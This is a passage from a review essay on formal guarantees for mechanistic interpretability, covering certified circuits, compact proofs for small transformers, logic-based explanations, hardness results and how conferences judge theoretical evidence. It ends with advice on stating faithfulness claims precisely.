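Most of the circuits that looked faithful on the examples were not faithful on nearby inputs, which is a strong argument against relying on a few inputs. The certified circuits are all robust by construction and need only a few more components.

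For the three classifiers, the certificate covers only the logit of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 for digits and photographs and 5 for traffic signs. A certified circuit could therefore choose the wrong class even when the model chooses the right one. For example, if the model gives the correct class a logit of 10 and another class 9, the circuit could give them 8 and 9.

A circuit that contains the whole network is always faithful, so researchers also want circuits to be small. Hadad and colleagues show how a search can fail to find a small circuit, using a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x for x between 0 and 1. The first two terms can be removed together without changing the output, but removing any single term changes it, so a search that removes one term at a time keeps all three.

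They prove that the search avoids this trap if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. They also give conditions that guarantee this, one of which is that any combination of activations taken from different inputs could also arise from a single input. Their example violates this condition because the two ReLU terms are always equal, so they could never be 0.2 and 0.7 on the same input. Neurons in trained networks are often correlated too, so the condition will be hard to meet.

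### Stability under changes to the dataset

A circuit also depends on the examples that researchers used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that small changes to this dataset do not change the circuit. They delete each example with probability p, run any circuit discovery algorithm on the remaining examples, and repeat this many times. A component belongs to the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs. If it is absent from more than that share, they certify that it does not belong, and otherwise they abstain. The guarantee holds for up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

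r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. If someone edits five examples, the random deletion removes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the algorithm then runs on the same data as before. So the share of runs that include a given component can fall by at most 0.41, and a component that appeared in more than 95% of runs will still appear in more than half.

Anani and colleagues state their theorem more strongly, claiming that the component keeps its certified status, but this does not follow. Suppose an algorithm includes a certain neuron unless the data contain one misleading photograph. Without the photograph, the neuron appears in every run. If someone adds the photograph, 90% of runs happen to delete it, and the neuron appears only in those. This is below the 95% threshold, so the procedure abstains.

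A guarantee of stability does not establish faithfulness. An algorithm that always returns the first ten neurons is stable, but its circuits explain nothing. Anani and colleagues therefore test separately whether their circuits preserve the model's behaviour. They report that their circuits have up to 56% higher accuracy on unusual images than uncertified circuits, and up to 80% fewer components. These results are useful evidence, but they come from experiments rather than the theorem.

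Their method needs only repeated runs of an existing algorithm, so they could apply it to GPT-2 and to large image classifiers.

### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved a property for all possible inputs, not just those near chosen examples. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward part. The dimensions given in the paper imply 8,320 parameters per model.

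There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by running it on all of them. But each additional number in the list would multiply the work by at least 64. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that use an understanding of how the model works.

They found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copies the numbers it attends to. In the list 59, 59, 59, 60, the 60 gets about 53% of the attention, just enough to outweigh the three 59s combined. Near-ties like this need careful handling in a proof.

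Their first shortcut uses a convexity argument. If the model is right on certain simpler lists made from the numbers in a given list, it is also right on the original list. The simpler lists contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This reduces the number of cases to the order of 64³, or 262,144. Even shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out.

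| Proof | Average accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 99.9% | 141 trillion |
| Check the simpler lists | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Consider two numbers at a time | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, with a cruder bound on sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

Proofs that used more understanding of the model were shorter, but they guaranteed less. Gross and colleagues found the link between faithfulness and tighter bounds when they compared proofs of similar length. Some of these proofs replace the matrix of attention scores with a simple approximation in which only the size of each number matters. The closer a model's matrix was to this approximation, the higher its guaranteed accuracy. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy between models.

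A tight bound from a short proof is therefore good evidence for an explanation, because if the explanation were badly wrong, the proof would have to allow for large errors. A loose bound is harder to interpret, because it may reflect an inefficient proof and not an unfaithful explanation. The last two rows of the table, for example, use the same models, but a better way of bounding sums doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

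Small errors also accumulate. When Gross and colleagues approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They found a way to bound such errors more tightly with little computation, without multiplying out the full matrices. Their proofs that simplify only the attention scores still guarantee an average accuracy of up to 67.5%.

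*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a later study of networks that perform group operations also found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length.

In these studies, people had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, a trained dictionary that describes the activations in many layers as combinations of a shared set of features. The proof propagates an error bound from layer to layer using each layer's Lipschitz constant. In the paper's experiments, which mainly use a language model with 33 million parameters, the method gives informative bounds within single feed-forward layers but not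 for the full model.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proposes changing the model to make it easier to check. One of its methods replaces a circuit's attention mechanism with a symbolic program. A solver can prove that a circuit makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a declared set, or find a counterexample. If engineers build the explanation into the model, they have good reason to consider it faithful, but the proof then applies only to the modified model.

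### Explanations that guarantee a prediction

Logic-based explanations prove claims about the input features. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, so dropping any feature from it breaks the guarantee.

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from census data. A classifier predicts an income of at least $50,000 for a married man with a high-school education who works 40 to 45 hours a week in sales and whose family relationship is "husband". His education, marital status, occupation and relationship together guarantee the prediction, whatever his sex and working hours.

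Marital status is on the list only because the definition covers every combination of values, including husbands who are not married. Yu and colleagues extract rules from the data, such as "if husband, then married", and exclude inputs that break them. The explanation then no longer includes marital status.

Impossible inputs also distort contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that could change the prediction if they took other values. In the example, marital status alone is such a set, but the man could not be unmarried and still be a husband. The rules fix this too, but a rule that holds for every person in the dataset may fail for the next applicant, and the guarantee then does not cover that applicant.

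The problem is much worse for text. If an explanation fixes five words of a 20-word review and the vocabulary has 30,000 words, the other 15 positions allow about 10⁶⁷ texts, almost all of them gibberish. If even one of them changes the classification, the five words are not a sufficient explanation. A guaranteed explanation is therefore likely to include most of the review, even if a few words determine the classification for any text a person would write.

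### What hardness results rule out

Guaranteed explanations are also hard to compute, because a ReLU network can compute any logical formula, giving 1 if the formula is true and 0 if it is false. It does this by combining simple operations. For inputs that are 0 or 1, ReLU(x + y − 1) computes "x and y", and 1 − x computes "not x". Deciding whether some choice of inputs makes a formula true is an NP-complete problem. Nobody has an algorithm that solves it quickly for all formulas, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

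If the network outputs 0 for some input, the smallest set of features that guarantees this output is empty exactly when the network outputs 0 for every input, which means that no assignment makes the formula true. A fast algorithm that always found this smallest explanation would therefore also solve the NP-complete problem.

The same argument applies to circuits. A circuit that always outputs 0 matches the network on all inputs of zeros and ones exactly when no input makes the formula true. So even checking a proposed circuit can be hard. Hadad and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that exact verification of networks with piecewise linear activations is NP-hard. Finding the smallest circuit also means choosing among subsets of the network's filters, and a network with 72 filters has about 5 × 10²¹ subsets.

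Hadad and colleagues adopt an easier goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham's 2025 study of the computational complexity of circuit discovery. A quasi-minimal circuit must contain at least one component it can't do without. For 72 filters, a binary search finds one with about 7 checks, while ensuring that no single component is removable can take up to 2,628. But a quasi-minimal circuit may contain many unnecessary components, and each check may still be a hard verification problem.

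If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, no algorithm can be both exact and fast on every network. The networks people train may still be easier cases. In Hadad and colleagues' main test of input robustness, the verifier ran out of time on only 1% to 5% of the circuits found by checking examples. An algorithm can also give up some exactness, for instance by sometimes answering "unknown". The argument above does not cover approximate explanations, which need their own hardness results.

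### From small networks to language models

The largest network that Hadad and colleagues certified has no attention layers and, judging by its layer sizes, about 273,000 parameters. Recent work covers GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but with more limited guarantees.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify that the token receiving the most attention from a head stays the same when every number in the embeddings changes by at most ε. They also search for changes within this limit that would make a different token receive the most attention. Cases where they find one cannot be certified, so the search gives an upper limit on the share of cases that can be.

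| Model and layer | ε | Certified | Upper limit | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 minutes |

The method is close to optimal in the first layer but far from it in the second, and GPT-2 medium has 24 layers. Beyond the first layer, Zhang and colleagues also estimate part of the error from samples and multiply the estimate by a safety factor. This is not a proof, although they found no counterexample in 450 tests. The dispute over attention also showed that a stable attention pattern does not necessarily reveal what drove the output.

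The certificates can still add to a finding based on single inputs. Earlier researchers identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small that attend to repeated names. With ε = 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues certified one head on all 60 test sentences and the other on only one sentence. The earlier finding concerned unaltered texts, so this result does not contradict it.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closer to proving that an explanation is faithful. They study simpler networks that are trained to imitate parts of a language model and have features people can label. For GPT-2, they prove limits on how far these replacements can differ from the original computation when words are swapped for synonyms. The proven limits were larger in later layers. The largest differences they could find also grew, so loose bounds were not the only cause.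 Using the verifier's bounds to retrain one replacement reduced its proven limit by about 90%.

But their verifier cannot follow a set of inputs through the whole model, so they build a separate region for each layer from activations that altered texts produced there. A combination of synonyms they never ran could produce activations outside a layer's region, and the proof would not cover it.

Deployed models are much larger. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in Huang and Chan's deletion tests, is small by current standards but has more than 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 medium.

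A ReLU network is exactly linear in a small enough region around almost any input, so a proof about such a region is again about a linear model, the simplification these proofs were meant to avoid. Zhang and colleagues estimate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. A region of that size contains no real text except the original, so a proof about it does not cover removing or replacing a word.

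Larger regions avoid this, but they can make the explanation useless. When Hadad and colleagues let each pixel of a digit change by 0.005, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1, their certified circuits averaged 14.5 of the network's 31 neurons. When they let each pixel change by 0.05, the circuits averaged 28.8 neurons.

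## What researchers and reviewers accept as evidence

Nobody can yet verify a whole deployed language model, so authors who claim that an explanation method is faithful usually support the claim with a lemma about a simpler model and some experiments. Conferences publish rules for how reviewers should judge whether this evidence is sufficient, and researchers have published opinions about what should count, but it is harder to establish how reviewers actually decide.

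### The written rules

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asked authors in its main track to choose a contribution type. NeurIPS expects most papers to be "General", but authors can choose "Theory" if their main contribution is a set of proofs, or "Negative Results" if it is a finding that something does not work. Reviewers apply different standards to each type, and nobody can change the type after submission.

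For theory papers, NeurIPS tells reviewers that correctness comes first, though it does not expect them to check every line of a proof. Reviewers should not penalize authors for leaving out experiments. They should judge assumptions against "the novelty of the result and standard norms of the existing literature". Under these guidelines, reviewers can count precedent in favor of an assumption, such as the constant attention weights in LRP.

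For general papers, reviewers ask whether theory or experiments support the claims well. Reviewers can therefore hold the same theorem to different standards, depending on what the paper claims. A theorem about one attention layer can be enough for a theory paper. But if a paper presents a new method and calls it faithful for language models, reviewers have to ask whether the theorem supports that claim about language models.

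Counterexamples and impossibility theorems could count as negative results, which have to be surprising as well as correct. NeurIPS's example of an unsurprising result is a proof that a linear classifier cannot separate classes with a nonlinear boundary, which is rigorous and important but already known. A new proof that LRP can give equivalent networks different scores might fail for the same reason, since Sundararajan and colleagues showed this for older LRP rules in 2017. Negative results don't have to include a remedy.

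NeurIPS requires authors to complete a checklist and rejects papers without one before review. Authors must answer whether the claims in their abstract and introduction match "how much the results can be expected to generalize". They may mention a larger goal as motivation if they make clear that they have not reached it. They should state every assumption behind a theorem and provide a complete proof. They should also point out strong assumptions, consider how these might fail in practice, and explain what would follow if they did. The checklist's examples include independence assumptions and approximations that hold only locally, both of which are common in proofs about explanation methods. NeurIPS instructs reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations.

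ICML, another leading conference, asks its 2026 reviewers whether proofs are "correct and based on reasonable assumptions". It does not define "reasonable", so one reviewer could accept an assumption because it holds in trained networks, and another because theorists usually make it. ICML also tells reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, so a correct theorem about a tiny model can get the top score for soundness and a low one for significance. ICML counts removing a restrictive assumption from an earlier theorem as original work, which gives theorists a reason to extend a one-layer proof to include residual connections.

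Acceptance doesn't guarantee that anyone checked the proof closely. ICML's reviewers rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and levels 2 and 3 both cover reviewers who may not have checked the mathematics carefully. An earlier ICML form asked reviewers to name the proofs they had checked. Some errors survive review, such as the missing term in Lopardo and colleagues' LIME formula.

Under the 2026 guide for ICLR, a large conference, reviewers assess whether a paper supports its claims and whether its results, theoretical or empirical, are correct and rigorous. The criteria do not mention assumptions. Reviewers may ask for limited additional experiments. The journal TMLR gives one of its certifications to papers whose contributions are novel, clear and "well supported with evidence, theory, or analysis", so theory alone can be enough support for that certification.

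None of the three large conferences requires assumptions to be realistic. AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, comes closest by asking reviewers to consider whether "the assumptions, proofs, and derivations are correct". Because an assumption in a theorem is a condition rather than a claim about the world, a reviewer may check only that the proof uses it properly. Read literally, the wording would exclude most theory about transformers, since assumptions such as the absence of residual connections are false for any standard transformer.

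Reviewers have a good reason not to require realism. A more realistic model would have made Shanklin and colleagues' four-input example harder to check without strengthening their point. Unrealistic assumptions do harm when authors claim more than the theorem covers. The NeurIPS question about generalization directly addresses this problem, but authors answer it about their own papers.

### Two published reviews

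The ICLR guide reprints two reviews from earlier conferences as examples of good reviewing. The reviewed papers are about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards, not explanation methods. But both reviewers had to judge theory that might cover only a simpler case than the one the authors cared about.

The first paper introduced Dual-AC, a method that trains a policy, which chooses actions, together with a value function, which predicts future rewards. The authors had criticized earlier work for only covering value functions stored as tables, with a separate entry for each situation. The reviewer noticed that one of the paper's own theorems seemed to require a value function that could represent the true values exactly. A table can do this, but a neural network may not be able to, so the assumption could be almost as restrictive as the one the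 authors had criticized. The reviewer also could not follow a proof step in which a square disappeared, and questioned whether another theorem was new. The reviewer still leaned toward acceptance and offered to raise the score if the authors clarified these points.

The second paper proposed a change to temporal-difference learning, a standard way of training value functions, to stop a model from treating successive situations as too similar. The authors claimed that this problem was most pressing for nonlinear models, but the reviewer objected that part of their analysis covered only the linear case. The reviewer recommended rejection and asked for "a proof or any kind of evidence that the proposed approach is sound".

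The linear analysis was only one of the reviewer's many objections. The reviewer also thought the authors had never demonstrated the problem they wanted to solve, that most of their results were not statistically significant, and that the experiments lacked important details. We therefore cannot tell how much the gap between the linear and nonlinear cases contributed to the recommendation.

ICLR chose these reviews as good examples, and its guide omits the authors' replies and the final decisions. The reviews show which objections the conference considers legitimate, but not how often reviewers raise them or whether such papers are accepted. The objection to the second paper applies equally to an author who analyses an explanation method on a linear model and then claims that it works on a transformer.

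The accepted papers by Ali, Wen and their colleagues also relied on strong simplifications, but both groups ran experiments on trained transformers, which may have helped their papers get accepted. Public reviews would give an incomplete count of similar papers that were rejected, because ICML publishes the reviews of all accepted papers but those of rejected papers only if the authors agree.

### Opinions on idealized theory

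Simon and colleagues are among the most optimistic about simplified settings. They count exactly solvable models as the first of five lines of evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and compare them to the hydrogen atom and the harmonic oscillator in physics. But they want experiments to verify every major development unambiguously. They say that assumptions about a network's weights can be useful, but that theorists should eventually derive them from the training process and should state explicitly what their theory cannot describe.

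They argue that such experiments are unusually easy to run because researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient in a network. This makes it harder to justify leaving a lemma about transformers untested.

Simon and colleagues' standards are for a theory of how networks learn, but a claim that explanations are faithful may need stricter ones. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to worst-case guarantees, and expect their theory to fail for many small or handcrafted networks. They accept these failures because they want a simple account of realistic networks. The product of three numbers, the counterexample that refuted a general claim about AttnLRP, would therefore be weak evidence against the kind of theory they want.

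In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) is more critical of idealized theory, arguing that theorems about idealized limits rarely yield observable predictions about real models, so experiments cannot prove them wrong. Their "external validity remains unknown until tested". Diaz-Rodriguez proposes that researchers work out what they should observe in a modern network if an idea from a simple model is right, then design an experiment to look for it, including a case where the idea predicts no effect.

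For example, when a linear boundary can separate two classes, training a linear classifier with certain common loss functions provably moves it gradually toward the boundary with the widest margin, the distance to the nearest training example. If deep networks behave similarly, their suitably normalized margins should keep growing even after they classify every training example correctly. Lyu and Li extended the theory to a class of deep networks and observed this growth in networks trained on two image datasets.

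The same approach could test whether the formulas for one attention layer describe a full transformer. In the one-layer classifier, deleting a word with a value of zero raises a positive output, but only if the attention weights can change. A researcher could check whether this also happens in a full transformer by deleting neutral words that receive a lot of attention. If the output rose just as much with fixed attention weights, the cause would not be attention shifting to the remaining words.

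A positive result would still not establish that individual explanations are faithful. Diaz-Rodriguez looks for coarse patterns, such as a quantity that is "usually increasing", and allows some exceptions. This is sensible for testing a general idea about how networks work, but the decision an auditor cares about may be one of the exceptions.

Diaz-Rodriguez argues that reviewers should ask whether a claim is specific enough for evidence to contradict it, rather than demand more theorems or reject a paper mainly because it lacks a fully general proof. Diaz-Rodriguez also complains that reviewers often mistake complicated theory for depth. Lipton and Steinhardt made a related criticism in 2018, of mathematics that impresses readers without supporting the claim.

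A lemma about faithfulness can mislead readers when a paper uses "faithful" in two senses. For example, an author might define "faithful" as matching the leave-one-out scores of a linear model, prove a lemma about it, and then use "faithful" in the abstract to mean that the method reveals why a language model gave its answer. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't establish the claim in the abstract.

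### Starting from what users need

Haufe and colleagues would begin earlier, before anyone has designed a method. They propose six steps:

1. Find out what information users and other stakeholders need.
2. Turn those needs into formal requirements and problems.
3. Design methods that solve these problems.
4. Analyse the methods theoretically against the requirements.
5. Test them on data for which the right explanation is known.
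6. Improve other qualities, such as robustness.

A lemma about a simplified model belongs to the fourth step. An author who has skipped the first two steps may prove that the method has some property without giving any reason to think that users need it.

Research on algorithmic recourse, which recommends changes that would reverse an unfavourable decision, shows the benefit of formalizing a problem first. Karimi and colleagues defined the task as finding the smallest set of interventions that would change the model's output, given a causal model of how the features affect one another. This let them prove that a general solution requires perfect knowledge of the causal model, which observational data alone cannot provide, so they developed algorithms that need only partial knowledge. If they had started with an algorithm and tested it on a few datasets, they might never have discovered the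 assumptions behind it.

For the fifth step, researchers can add artificial features to realistic data. In one benchmark, they added synthetic lesions to brain scans, so they knew which parts of each image distinguished the classes. Haufe and colleagues concede that such benchmarks provide only partial validation, because they cannot cover every situation that occurs in practice, and recommend adding theoretical analysis where possible. Benchmark results, like proofs about small models, are most decisive when they show that a method fails.

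Haufe and colleagues reject two kinds of evidence that many papers rely on. They argue that human ratings are not enough on their own, because experts could reject a correct explanation when a model may be using a real pattern they don't know about. They also cite research in which people accepted an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. They reject deletion tests because these tests reward methods for giving high scores to suppressor variables. If an author supports a lemma with a deletion test on a full transformer, a reviewer who agrees with Haufe and colleagues would not be satisfied, but a reviewer who wants to know only what the model computes might be.

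Both reviewers should accept the kind of test that Sarpong and Commey describe, which comes from Bastings and colleagues. Researchers add a shortcut to the training data, such as a word that reveals the label. They verify that the trained model relies on the shortcut, then check whether an explanation method ranks it near the top. The word should score highly on either view because it is associated with the label and the model uses it. Researchers can run the test on a full transformer, but a method that finds one obvious shortcut may still miss subtler influences.

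### A reporting checklist for attributions

Sarpong and Commey have also proposed a checklist for studies that use additive attributions. It has ten items in three parts:

| Part | What authors should report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output it explains; what counts as a feature; the baseline |
| The method | What it means for a feature to be absent; the path or sampling scheme; which axioms hold and which do not; approximation error and randomness |
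| The evidence | Whether the scores change when someone randomizes the model's weights or the training labels; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; failure modes that may apply |

The list is a proposal, not a standard that the research community has adopted. Following it would make many papers easier to interpret. For example, the item on axioms would require anyone who proves conservation for a method to say which other properties the method lacks. The last item would require anyone using Shapley values to mention correlated features.

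Sarpong and Commey say that five choices determine an attribution, and the checklist names all of them except the conservation rule. An author who uses LRP could therefore follow the checklist without stating that the method treats attention weights as constants.

The checklist also sets no standard for how good the results must be. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with a model that predicts the probability that a borrower will default, and they report an infidelity of 0.012. Infidelity is an average squared error, so the attributions typically mispredict the change in the probability of default by about 11 percentage points (the square root of 0.012 is about 0.11). That could be more than a typical borrower's entire risk of default. Readers can't tell whether this is a good result without knowing how large the changes were.

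Authors can also complete all ten items without connecting a theorem to the model they explain. For example, if a lemma assumes that no token receives more than 5% of the attention, they don't have to measure the attention weights in the trained network. The NeurIPS checklist comes closer because it prompts authors to consider how their assumptions might be violated in practice.

### Rewriting an overstated claim

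Suppose an author proves a lemma about one attention layer, tests the method on a full transformer, and writes, "Our lemma shows the method is faithful for transformers." Readers can't tell from this sentence what "faithful" means, which transformers the claim covers, or which part of it is proved. Changing "shows" to "suggests" would make the claim more modest without answering any of these questions.

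Here is a version that separates the proof from the experiment, with invented numbers:

> We prove that, for every one-layer attention classifier that satisfies Assumptions 1–3, each token's score is within 0.01 of the change in the logit when the mask token replaces that token. We have no proof for deeper models. In a 12-layer BERT model trained to classify film reviews, the scores were within 0.1 of the measured change for 93% of tokens in 1,000 unseen reviews. Among tokens whose replacement changed the logit by at least 0.5, 71% had scores that close.

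The first sentence replaces "faithful" with a measurable property and says which models the proof covers. With its assumptions and proof written out, that claim could be the main result of a theory paper without any experiments. The second sentence prevents readers from extending the guarantee to BERT.

The third sentence describes a result from one model on one kind of text. It does not guarantee anything about the next review or cover deleting a token or masking two together. The test is simple to run, since testing every token in a 200-token review takes 201 runs of the model, one for the original and one for each replacement.

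The last sentence is necessary because most tokens in a review may have almost no effect. A method that gave every token a score of zero would be within 0.1 of the truth for all of those tokens, so it might also reach 93%, but it would get none of the influential tokens right. The 71% is therefore a better measure of the method than the 93%. An auditor can also see from it that the scores were wrong by more than 0.1 for 29% of the tokens that mattered most.

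The author should also avoid writing that the experiment "confirms the lemma". The lemma is about one-layer models, so it would be true even if the method failed completely on BERT. Success on BERT also doesn't show that the method works there for the reason given in the proof. To argue for that, the author would have to check whether BERT's attention layers satisfy the proof's assumptions, or test a prediction that depends on the proposed mechanism.

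If the experiment had measured only a rank correlation of 0.6 between the scores and the effects of masking, the author could not claim that the scores predict the size of those effects. The third and fourth sentences would have to be replaced with: "In a 12-layer BERT model trained to classify film reviews, the ranking of tokens by score had an average correlation of 0.6 with their ranking by measured effect."

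An abstract can make the same distinction in one sentence: "We prove that the scores closely match the effect of masking any single token in a class of one-layer attention classifiers, and find that they often approximate this effect in a BERT model trained on film reviews." In the introduction, the author can mention hoping to extend the proof to full transformers, as long as they also state that they have not done so in this paper.
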